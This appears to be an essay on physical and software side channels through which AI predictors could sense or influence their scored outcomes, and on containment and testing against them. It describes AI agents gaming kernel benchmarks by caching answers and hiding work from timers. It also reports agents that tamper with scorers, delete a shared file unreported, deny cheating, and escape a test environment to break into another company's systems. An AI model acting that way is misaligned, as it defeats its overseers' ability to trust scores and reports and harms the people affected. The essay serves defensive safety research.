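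Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a new sensor in this way, because its programmer has to decide beforehand what can affect what. Their attempts to simulate the circuits support this. A simulation of the oscillators that included all the stray capacitance they expected didn't oscillate. A simulation of the circuit that needed the oscilloscope worked, but only because someone had already identified the oscilloscope's role and added it to the model.

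A score that comes entirely from a simulator cannot reward a physical route that the simulator leaves out. Bird and Layzell see this as a drawback because they want new sensors, but it is an advantage for a designer of safe predictors.

### Three conditions for a new sensor

Bird and Layzell argue that selection can shape a device into a new sensor only if the device operates in the physical world and its components have no fixed roles and are sensitive to many kinds of physical influence. They know of only one earlier device that meets these conditions. In 1958 Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where electric current made iron threads grow between them. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day, the threads grew into an "ear" that could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

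The physical effects of a neural network running on digital chips matter only if they can affect its score, which is possible with live forecasts but not with settled outcomes.

A digital chip's designers give each transistor a fixed role and use a clock to make the circuits wait until voltages have settled. Training changes numbers in memory, not the circuits, so it cannot rewire a GPU the way Thompson's search rewired a corner of a chip. The network's parameters are more like Thompson's cells, because nobody assigns a role to an individual parameter and training can use it for anything that improves the score.

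Digital components also meet the sensitivity condition poorly, because they are designed to tolerate small disturbances. A voltage slightly below the proper level for a 1 still counts as a 1, so radio waves that would affect a bare transistor normally don't change a calculation. Physical influences can still affect a calculation through clocks, temperature and power readings, and race conditions.

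All of this is much more reassuring about whether a predictor might sense its surroundings than about whether it might influence them. Treating a range of voltages as 0 or 1 protects the calculation from its environment, but the calculation can still affect that environment. Programs that give the same answer can differ in running time and power draw, as the measurements of language models with and without step-by-step thinking show.

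### A fingerprinting attack with the wrong explanation

A trained classifier can exploit a side channel that its developers have misidentified. *When Machine Learning Tells the Wrong Story* (Cook, 2024) describes such a case, an attack on web browsers by Shusterman and colleagues. The attack used a program in one browser tab to identify which of 100 websites the user was loading in another. Every two milliseconds for 15 seconds, the program timed a read of an array as large as the processor's cache. A classifier trained on these timings identified the correct website up to 91.4% of the time.

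Shusterman and colleagues thought this worked because a loading website pushes some of the array out of the cache. Cook, then a student at MIT, replaced the array with a program that simply counted as fast as it could. This program didn't have to read anything through the cache, yet accuracy rose from 91.4% to 96.6% in Chrome on Linux and from 72.6% to 96.6% in Safari.

Cook and colleagues then ruled out explanations one by one, keeping each change in place as they added the next.

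| Change to the counting attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2% |
| Processor frequency fixed | 94.2% |
| Attacker and victim on separate processor cores | 94.0% |
| Movable interrupts sent to a different core | 88.2% |

An interrupt makes a processor core pause its current work to handle something else, such as data arriving from the network. Loading a website causes many interrupts, and the attacker's program cannot count while its core is handling one. Some kinds of interrupt have to run on every core, so Cook's group could not move them. Instead, the group recorded every pause in the counting. Interrupts accounted for over 99% of the pauses of at least 100 nanoseconds.

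The original explanation had also led Shusterman and colleagues to suggest a weak defence, disturbing the cache. In Cook's tests, this reduced the accuracy of their attack only from 78.4% to 76.2%, while generating extra interrupts reduced it to 55.3%.

Cook concludes that a model's accuracy can prove a signal exists without showing where it comes from. A predictor whose score improves when it computes for longer on certain questions could present the same problem. Its operators might blame the technician who notices the machine is busy, move the machine to a locked room, and leave the real route open. They could only tell whether the move had worked by checking if the improvement went away.

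### Learning to use a cache

*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to search for cache attacks, framed as a guessing game. A victim program holds a secret memory address. At each step, the attacker can read one of its own addresses and see whether the read was fast or slow, make the victim use the secret address, or guess the secret address. A correct guess earns a reward and a wrong one a penalty. Each step also carries a small penalty, which favours short attacks.

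The attacker receives no description of the cache. A human expert would normally start by reverse-engineering the processor, and working out its rule for discarding cached data can alone take up to 100 hours. AutoCAT found working attacks on several real processors whose rules were unknown. It also got past several defences and discovered an attack that Luo and colleagues named StealthyStreamline, which avoids detectors that count the victim's slow reads and leaks information up to 71% faster than earlier attacks of its type on real machines. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) builds on the method and notes that it works for any internal cache structure, as long as the learner can act and observe.

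AutoCAT is weaker evidence than the radio experiment that learning finds unplanned routes. The researchers chose the cache and gave the attacker a way to time its reads, so the attacker discovered only sequences of actions. But the attacker started with no model of the cache, which supports SilentCal's warning about systems that learn by trial and error.

### Programs that fooled their own timers

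Since 2025, developers have used language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU (unrelated to operating system kernels). Typically, the model writes a kernel, an automatic test checks the results and measures the running time, and the model tries again. The score therefore comes from a physical quantity, the time a real chip takes.

In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed that its "AI CUDA Engineer", which combined a language model with evolutionary search, made programs 10 to 100 times faster. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that outsiders couldn't reproduce the gains and that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then admitted that its system had sometimes used a memory exploit in the testing code to avoid the check for correct results, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

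Developers reported many similar cases in 2026. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some early kernels appeared to run more than 1,000 times faster than the original. Tests usually run a kernel many times to get a reliable average, so a kernel could compute the answer once, store it, and return it on every later run. It passed the correctness check because the answer was right.

Other kernels exploited the timer. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at once. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) shows a kernel that puts the real work on a second stream and returns immediately. The timer measures only the main stream, so it stops while the GPU is still working. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also reports AI agents writing code that got around the timer or exploited the repeated runs. *CANN Bench* (2026) has defences against a more direct method, in which the submitted code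 alters the timing functions.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 exploits from public reports about KernelBench, a widely used test of GPU code. Eleven attack the procedure for timing the code or checking its results, and the other four exploit patterns in the test problems. One project, CUDA-L1, reported the trick with the second stream in 82 of 250 runs.

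These kernels changed the recorded time without a matching change in the actual running time. The test's designers had assumed the two would agree, much as the early proofs about seL4 assumed that nothing outside their model of the machine mattered. The stored answers also resemble Lampson's storage channels, since one run leaves something behind that affects the next.

All of this happened in software. Kernels could presumably also lower their measured times physically, for example by leaving the chip cooler so that it ran at a higher frequency, but none of these works describes a kernel that did. One likely reason is that software loopholes are easier to find and yield much larger speedups. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identified six kinds of cheating during reinforcement learning, none of which required a trick with the timer. For example, the model would call the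 existing routine instead of writing a new one, or run a kernel and ignore its result. A search that can gain a factor of 1,000 by storing an answer is unlikely to settle on a one per cent gain from a cooler chip. If developers close the software loopholes, the smaller physical gains will make up more of what is left to find.

### How often current models cheat

Recent tests give some idea of how often AI agents take such shortcuts. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted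 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

The results below come from Gray Swan, some of them through InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
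| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating in its cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates across 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. With that number of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The tasks also differ from Gray Swan's, so the lower figures for OpenAI's newer models don't by themselves show an improvement. When the institute questioned the models afterwards, most would not admit to doing anything wrong.

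The institute (AISI) used another language model to look for cheating in the record of each model's reasoning and actions. It treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. Such a monitor would miss even more of what passes through side channels, because a predictor that has come to think longer in cheap hours may never write down a reason, and its power draw isn't in the record at all. A low cheating rate is therefore good evidence that a model won't often take a shortcut it recognises, but little evidence about habits that selection has strengthened without the model representing them.

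InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Predictors scored on recorded outcomes pose a similar risk, because they could score well by looking up those outcomes.

### Sensing a signal and changing an outcome

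The evolved radio and the fingerprinting classifier both sensed something through a route nobody had planned. The circuits that stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron or an oscilloscope also depended on their surroundings. None of these systems gained by changing anything outside itself. AutoCAT's attacker did change the state of the cache, but only to make the victim's secret easier to read.

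The GPU kernels and the cheating agents affected their own scores through software. Thompson's unconnected cells acted through a physical route, but their influence stayed within the circuit. None of these experiments could have shown a predictor using a physical side channel to change the outcome it was scored on, because none scored a predictor on an outcome that its hardware could affect. The closest result is from the population-based training that rewarded learners for changing their own future data, but those learners did so through their ordinary outputs.

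Blind search would also find such a route much more slowly than it found the radio. Thompson's program scored 250,000 circuits at five seconds each, with little noise in the scores. A predictor of hourly electricity prices gets one score an hour, so the same number of trials would take more than 28 years. Running several versions at once would not help much because they would all affect the same price. The search would be far quicker for an outcome that changes every few seconds and is close to the machine, such as the temperature of its room.

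A language model may not need so many trials. Models wrote the kernels that hid work on a second stream, and they had presumably read a lot about GPUs and their timers, so they could write the trick directly instead of finding it one flipped bit at a time. Such a model would also have read that electricity prices rise with demand, so it may not need many trials to find a route through those prices.

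## Closing the routes and testing for missed ones

A search can exploit a side channel only if some of the predictor's computations look different from outside. Engineers can therefore block many routes at once, including some that nobody has listed, by making every run look the same from outside. They can weaken the remaining differences with distance, metal shielding and separate equipment, then run an experiment to look for routes they missed.

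Proposals for confining an oracle have mostly focused on its answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways to control an oracle that acts on the world only through its answers. Every real computer also affects the world by drawing power and warming its room. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) did consider side channels, and warned that an AI might send messages by adjusting its computation to vary its power use.

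Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment measures by how much inconvenience and cost developers would tolerate. Light containment, such as firewalls and virtual machines, is simple and convenient. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware, keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence and costs so much that a developer who used it would fall behind competitors.

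### Fixed release times

The easiest measure is to choose the release time before the run starts. If the operators choose 6 p.m., the system holds the answer until then, however early it finishes, and sends it as one encrypted message of a standard length. Response times and packet sizes then reveal nothing about the answer. The server's log must also leave out the true finishing time, which the delay is meant to hide.

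The drawback is that every question takes as long as the slowest one. If the predictor needs ten minutes for most companies and four hours for one, the operators have to hold each ten-minute answer for another 3 hours and 50 minutes. They could set an earlier deadline, but then some runs won't finish. In those cases the system should send its best answer so far in the usual format, because an error message would reveal that the question was hard.

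A fixed release time doesn't hide what happens during the run, so the technician can still hear the fans. *Side Channels* gives a similar example from cryptography. Making every encryption take the same time doesn't stop attackers from detecting cache misses, because a miss activates extra circuits and so draws more power.

### Fixed computation and power

To keep the fans from leaking information, the computer has to do the same amount of work on every question. If it finishes early, it can run dummy calculations until the release time, as large AI clusters do to fill dips in power use. Engineers can also lock the processor at a frequency low enough that it never reaches its power limit, which closes the path from power to timing that Hertzbleed used.

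This either uses more energy or reduces accuracy. At the Texas site in the electricity example, long thinking on every question would take 870 megawatts, compared with 495 for short answers. The operators could instead limit every question to a short answer, but the predictor would probably do worse on the hard ones. Power would still vary somewhat with the numbers being multiplied.

Babcock and colleagues list a more thorough option under heavy containment, which is to run the AI as a homomorphically encrypted computation. The computer then works on encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them. It can't take shortcuts for particular values, because the encryption hides them. Encrypted numbers also look random, so small differences in power use reveal very little about the unencrypted numbers. However, this is far slower than ordinary computation.

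Adding random variation is easier than removing the real variation, and some machines have used randomised clocks to add it. The noise makes a secret harder to read, though an observer can average it away over many runs. Noise doesn't protect an outcome that depends on a total, because random changes in the computer's load don't change its average effect on the electricity price.

### Deterministic runs

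A run is deterministic if the same inputs always lead to the same answer by the same steps. Engineers can make a run deterministic by fixing the order in which processors add numbers, the number of questions processed at once, and the seed of any random number generator. The state of the hardware then can't affect the answer through a race condition. Engineers can also repeat a run on another machine once the outcome is final. If the answers differ, something other than the listed inputs affected one of them.

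Deterministic runs are slower because processors wait for each other instead of adding numbers as they arrive. They also emit as much heat and radio energy as any other run. Because a second run would reproduce an erased answer, the operators have to restrict access to the predictor and the question until the outcome is final.

### Separate machines and sealed rooms

A predictor with its own computer shares no cache with other customers, and no other account can read its power use. The operators should also keep the recorded outcomes and the scoring program on a different machine, where the predictor can't flip their bits. The time protection described earlier then matters less, because there is no other program on the machine to protect.

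Virtual machines are a weaker substitute. Babcock and colleagues checked the major virtualisation and sandboxing products and found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in every one within the previous two years. They also point out that disconnecting a computer from the internet doesn't protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering.

A battery charged between runs can hide one server's load from the building's meter. This is much less practical for a whole data centre, because supplying an extra 375 megawatts for four hours would take 1,500 megawatt-hours of storage. An operator who wants to predict Texas electricity prices could more easily run the predictor on a different grid.

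*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) takes separation furthest. In it, an AI called BoMAI runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads BoMAI's text and types in a reward. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and BoMAI gets no reward for any remaining steps. The room is meant to block all known ways that information can travel. This would require the power supply and cooling to be inside too, or whatever crossed the walls to be constant.

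BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode, which is final before anything can leave the room. The causal graph therefore has no path from its actions, through the outside world, to that reward. This works for tasks that the operator can judge inside the room, such as whether an argument is convincing. It doesn't work for a forecast of next quarter's profit, which can't be scored until months after the door opens. It would work if the outcome were already settled, because the operator could bring a written record of it into the room.

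Cohen and colleagues nevertheless warn that a good causal diagram doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A very capable AI might suspect that its true reward is whatever number a certain memory cell contains. It might then trick the operator into starting something that later leads someone to alter that cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI can't tell from past data whether this theory is wrong.

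BoMAI is designed to favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode, on the assumption that a model that includes the outside world needs more. The evidence for this assumption is modest. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment.

### Shielding

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how well shielding placed around modern AI hardware could work. MIRI was interested in international agreements on the use of AI chips, under which inspectors would monitor a data centre's official connections. The data centre's owner might hide transmitters in the servers to evade this monitoring.

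A predictor's operators have no reason to hide transmitters from themselves, so they can skip the most expensive part of MIRI's plan, which is taking apart tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers. But they need to stop much smaller leaks, because a profit forecast might be only a few bits long. MIRI would accept leaks of several thousand bits per second, because copying a large model at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years.

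The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity of a noisy channel as

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Shielding lowers S, and a jammer raises N. To keep a 1-gigahertz band below 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be about 62 decibels weaker than the noise, a factor of 1.4 million. (Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.)

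Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. AI racks are harder to enclose because they need openings for air, power and optical cables. MIRI suggests routing all three through channels with at least two right-angle bends.

Other routes need other barriers:

- **Power cables.** Filters can't block everything, because they have to let the electricity through. They typically also pass frequencies up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that a 10-kilohertz band can carry 10,000 bits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise. It proposes adding noise to the cable, which it expects to leave tens of bits per second.
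- **Magnetic fields.** Slowly changing fields pass through metal. MIRI cites an experiment in which a program varied the load on a processor's cores and sent 40 bits per second through a metal enclosure to a receiver 1.5 metres away.
- **Cooling water.** Sound and electrical signals can travel along the water in a pipe. MIRI's remedy is to let the water fall through air inside a tank, which breaks the column.

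MIRI estimates the cost of materials at $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks that cost about $32 million. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and is based on three weeks of research without a prototype. *Side Channels* gives reason to expect more trouble, since filtering and properly separating the hundreds of cables that leave an air base's operations room can cost millions. Shielding also has to stay intact, and in an embassy in a hostile country, cleaners paid by the local secret police may loosen the seals.

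### Erasing memory and logs

Paul Christiano's schedule from the argument over butterfly effects is the most drastic form of erasure. The operators burn everything in the box except the register holding the answer, then read the answer. Christiano acknowledged that some information would still escape through the box's insulation and the flames, so the plan also relied on chaos to make the effects of that information unpredictable.

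For an erased forecast, the register has to last until the automatic system has scored the answer, but everything else, including working memory, temporary files and caches, can be deleted as soon as the run ends. Deciding whether to delete the logs is harder, because without them engineers can't investigate a crash or find out why the predictor computed for so long on one question. One compromise is to store the logs offline and leave them unread until the outcome is final, but somebody could copy them before then.

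Erasure also can't remove records that other people hold. The electricity company has its meter readings, a network operator may have stored packet sizes, and the technician remembers the noise.

### Limits on the answer

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a strict protocol for communicating with a confined AI. People would ask only a few yes-or-no questions, and a secure process would shuffle the answers before releasing them. A question would be safe only if both answers were equally likely and people could work out the answer independently. Each answer would carry at most one bit, leaving little room for a hidden message. However, this would rule out most useful forecasts, such as next year's profit, because people can't work them out independently.

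Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a looser version, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of allowed answers. The operators estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. People always read this oracle's answer, unlike a counterfactual oracle's, so the worst questions for it are those where naming an outcome makes that outcome likely, as when investors buy a share because the oracle picked it. Good questions have the same best answer whether or not the oracle says anything.

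A limit on the answer doesn't help if more information leaves by another route, such as a log that records running times in milliseconds.

### A capacity budget

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its guidance on covert channels treated bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high and those below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also advised that systems should, where possible, be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

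These thresholds suit large secrets. As *Side Channels* explains, at one bit per second it is hard to leak many satellite images but trivial to leak a 256-bit encryption key, which would take just over four minutes. A 4-bit forecast would take four seconds. Over an hour-long run, a channel at that rate could carry 3,600 bits, and one at the Orange Book's recording threshold could carry 360.

A predictor's operators therefore need to limit the total capacity of all side channels over the whole run. Suppose a run lasts an hour, the erased answer is 4 bits long, and the operators want the total to be below 2 bits. The table starts from a computer that already has an enclosure and a filtered power cable.

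| Route | Most bits per run | Further measure | Most bits per run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | 13.3 | Record only whether the run finished | 1 |
| Power cable | 36,000 | Run from a battery inside the enclosure | 0 |
| Radio | 520 | Keep receivers 100 times farther away | 0.05 |
| Magnetic field | 144,000 | Keep receivers 15 metres away | 0.2 |
| Total | About 180,500 | | About 1.3 |

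The figure for the power cable is based on 10 bits per second, at the low end of what MIRI expects to remain after its remedy. For radio, suppose that without the enclosure the signal would be as strong as the noise across a 1-gigahertz band. The enclosure weakens the signal by 100 decibels, so the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is 10⁻¹⁰. For such small values, log₂(1 + S/N) is about 1.44 × S/N, which makes the capacity 0.144 bits per second. At 100 times the distance, the signal is 10,000 times weaker.

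Suppose the magnetic field's 40 bits per second came from a 40-hertz band with equal signal and noise power. Close to a small source, the field falls with the cube of the distance. At 15 metres it is 1,000 times weaker than at 1.5 metres, so the signal power is a million times lower.

The final total is within the budget, but most of it is the one bit that records whether the run finished. That bit could do real damage, because an unfinished run suggests that the company is unusual, which is how the technician's rumour started. It is better to send an answer at the deadline every time and record nothing else.

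The figures are ceilings, but they depend on guesses about the strength of the signal, which engineers would have to measure.

The operators also need a separate limit in megawatts, because a limit in bits does not bound the effect on an outcome that depends on a total. The load affects electricity prices even if no one decodes information from it. In the earlier example, 375 megawatts moved the average price by 33 cents per megawatt-hour. At that rate, keeping the load within 1 megawatt of a fixed level limits the effect to less than a tenth of a cent per megawatt-hour.

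### Real runs, dummy runs and no runs

A budget covers only the routes that somebody thought to include. An experiment can detect others, because comparing outcomes doesn't require knowing how the computer affected them.

In each episode, a random draw decides whether the predictor does a real run, the computer does a dummy run with a similar load, or the computer stays off. The system hides every answer, as in an erasure event, so any difference between the conditions can't come from people reading the answers. The testers also keep the schedule secret, because a technician who knew that a run was real might behave differently.

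The dummy run should replay the load of an earlier real run on an unrelated question, because copying the load that the current question would have produced would also copy any information in that load. With this method, dummy runs last as long as real ones on average, but their length carries no information about the company in question.

| Comparison | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
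| Dummy run with no run | Effects of the load itself, such as heat, higher electricity demand, or staff reacting to a busy machine | Effects that depend on the question or the answer |
| Real run with dummy run | Effects of a leaked answer, or of a running time that reveals something about the question | Effects that both kinds of run share |
| Real run with no run | The total effect of using the predictor | The cause, and any effects that cancel out |

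For example, the testers should see the effect of average demand on electricity prices when they compare dummy runs with no runs, and the rumour about a company that took four hours when they compare real runs with dummy ones.

The testers should check how well the dummy load matches the real one. Callan and colleagues explain that measuring each signal separately and subtracting works badly. In their illustration, random errors averaging 0.5% of the signal's range made two recordings seem to differ by more than five times the true amount. The testers could instead use Callan and colleagues' alternation method, which switches quickly between short pieces of real and dummy work. Any signal at the switching frequency would show that the dummy load is not a perfect match.

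In the profit example, patterns A and B had the same average profit, but B made the profit easier to predict. The testers should therefore compare the predictor's errors as well as average outcomes. The predictor makes no forecast in the dummy episodes or when the computer stays off, but the testers can save its inputs and run it once the outcome is final and the run can't affect it. If runs are deterministic, the late forecast is the one it would have made at the time. Smaller errors in the episodes with real runs would suggest that running the predictor brings outcomes closer to its forecasts.

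### From a null result to a bound

Suppose a predictor of hourly electricity prices in Texas draws 375 megawatts while it runs. The testers assign 1,000 hours to each of the three conditions. Prices have a standard deviation of $10 per megawatt-hour, and the average price is 10 cents higher in hours with a dummy run than in hours with no run.

The standard error of that difference is

10 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.45 dollars.

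The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −$0.78 to $0.98. It includes zero, so the test found no clear effect. The interval also puts an upper bound on the effect, because an increase of more than $0.98 would be hard to reconcile with the data.

This bound is too loose to rule out an effect that there is good reason to expect. The earlier estimate for a load of this size was 33 cents, well inside the interval. Narrowing the margin from 88 cents to 33 would take about 7,100 hours in each condition, or 2.4 years in total.

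Testers can reduce the margin by using a price forecast from another source, made before the random draw. If the forecast accounts for 90% of the variance in prices, the remaining standard deviation is about $3.16, and the margin after 1,000 hours in each condition falls to 28 cents.

A useful bound on the predictor's gain in accuracy is harder to get. If squared errors vary as much as in the earlier electricity example, the margin on the difference in average squared error between the two conditions is about 12 points after 1,000 hours in each. The predictor in that example gained only 3.3 points, so this test would probably miss a gain of that size.

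These calculations treat every hour as independent. If a run in one hour also affects the next, the testers have to leave gaps between episodes or assign longer blocks of time, and the test takes longer.

### Later versions and rare effects

A bound from such a test applies only to the predictor as it behaved during the test. Further training could strengthen a habit that was too weak to notice. A predictor that plans might use a route only when doing so is valuable, such as in late summer when electricity is scarce, and a test in spring would miss that. It might also behave differently if it could tell that it was being tested.

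Military testing of radio emissions deals with a similar problem. According to *Side Channels*, testers listen to a device and also feed it signals that imitate the worst case, in which an attacker has taken over the device and is trying to set up a covert channel. For a predictor, testers could make some of the dummy runs as heavy or as light as the hardware allows, and switch between them in the pattern they expect to affect the outcome most. The result would be some evidence about later versions on the same hardware, because it would depend on what the machine can do and not on how one version behaves. The test wouldn't cover leaked answers, and the testers might choose the wrong pattern.

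Rare effects are a separate difficulty. If an effect occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

MIRI uses the same formula to calculate how many devices inspectors need to check. If an effect occurs in one of every 1,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of detecting it. If it occurs in three of every 1,000, the chance rises to 95%. If the effect never appears in 1,000 runs, it could therefore still have a rate of up to about 0.3%.

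Suppose the rare effect is a price spike from $40 to $5,000. At a rate of 0.3%, such spikes would add almost $15 to the average price, far more than the supposed upper bound of 98 cents. The bound fails because the $10 standard deviation came from hours without spikes.

### Changing the model or the machine

Once engineers know about a route, they can add it to the causal model or remove it from the machine. For the electricity price, they could add an arrow from the computer's load to the price and use a path-specific objective that scores each forecast against the estimated price under some default load.

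That estimate has to be right in every hour that counts toward the score. If the model estimates that 375 megawatts adds 30 cents to the price when it really adds 33, the score still includes 3 cents of the predictor's influence. In a hot week when the true effect is a dollar and the estimate is still 30 cents, the score includes 70 cents of it. Customers also still pay the real price, because the correction changes only the score.

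Fixing the load doesn't require anyone to know how the price responds. It also protects against receivers that nobody has identified, since the signal reaching a technician or a market is the same whatever the predictor is working on. The drawbacks are slower answers and wasted electricity, or a worse predictor. If the operators can accept these drawbacks, removing the effects that the predictor can vary is usually the better choice.

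Modelling is better suited to effects that the predictor can't vary, such as the demand from a site that always draws 870 megawatts.

Even after removing a route, engineers should leave its arrow in the graph and repeat the measurements from time to time. A loose seal on the enclosure, or a software update that lets the processor slow down when it is idle, could reopen the route.
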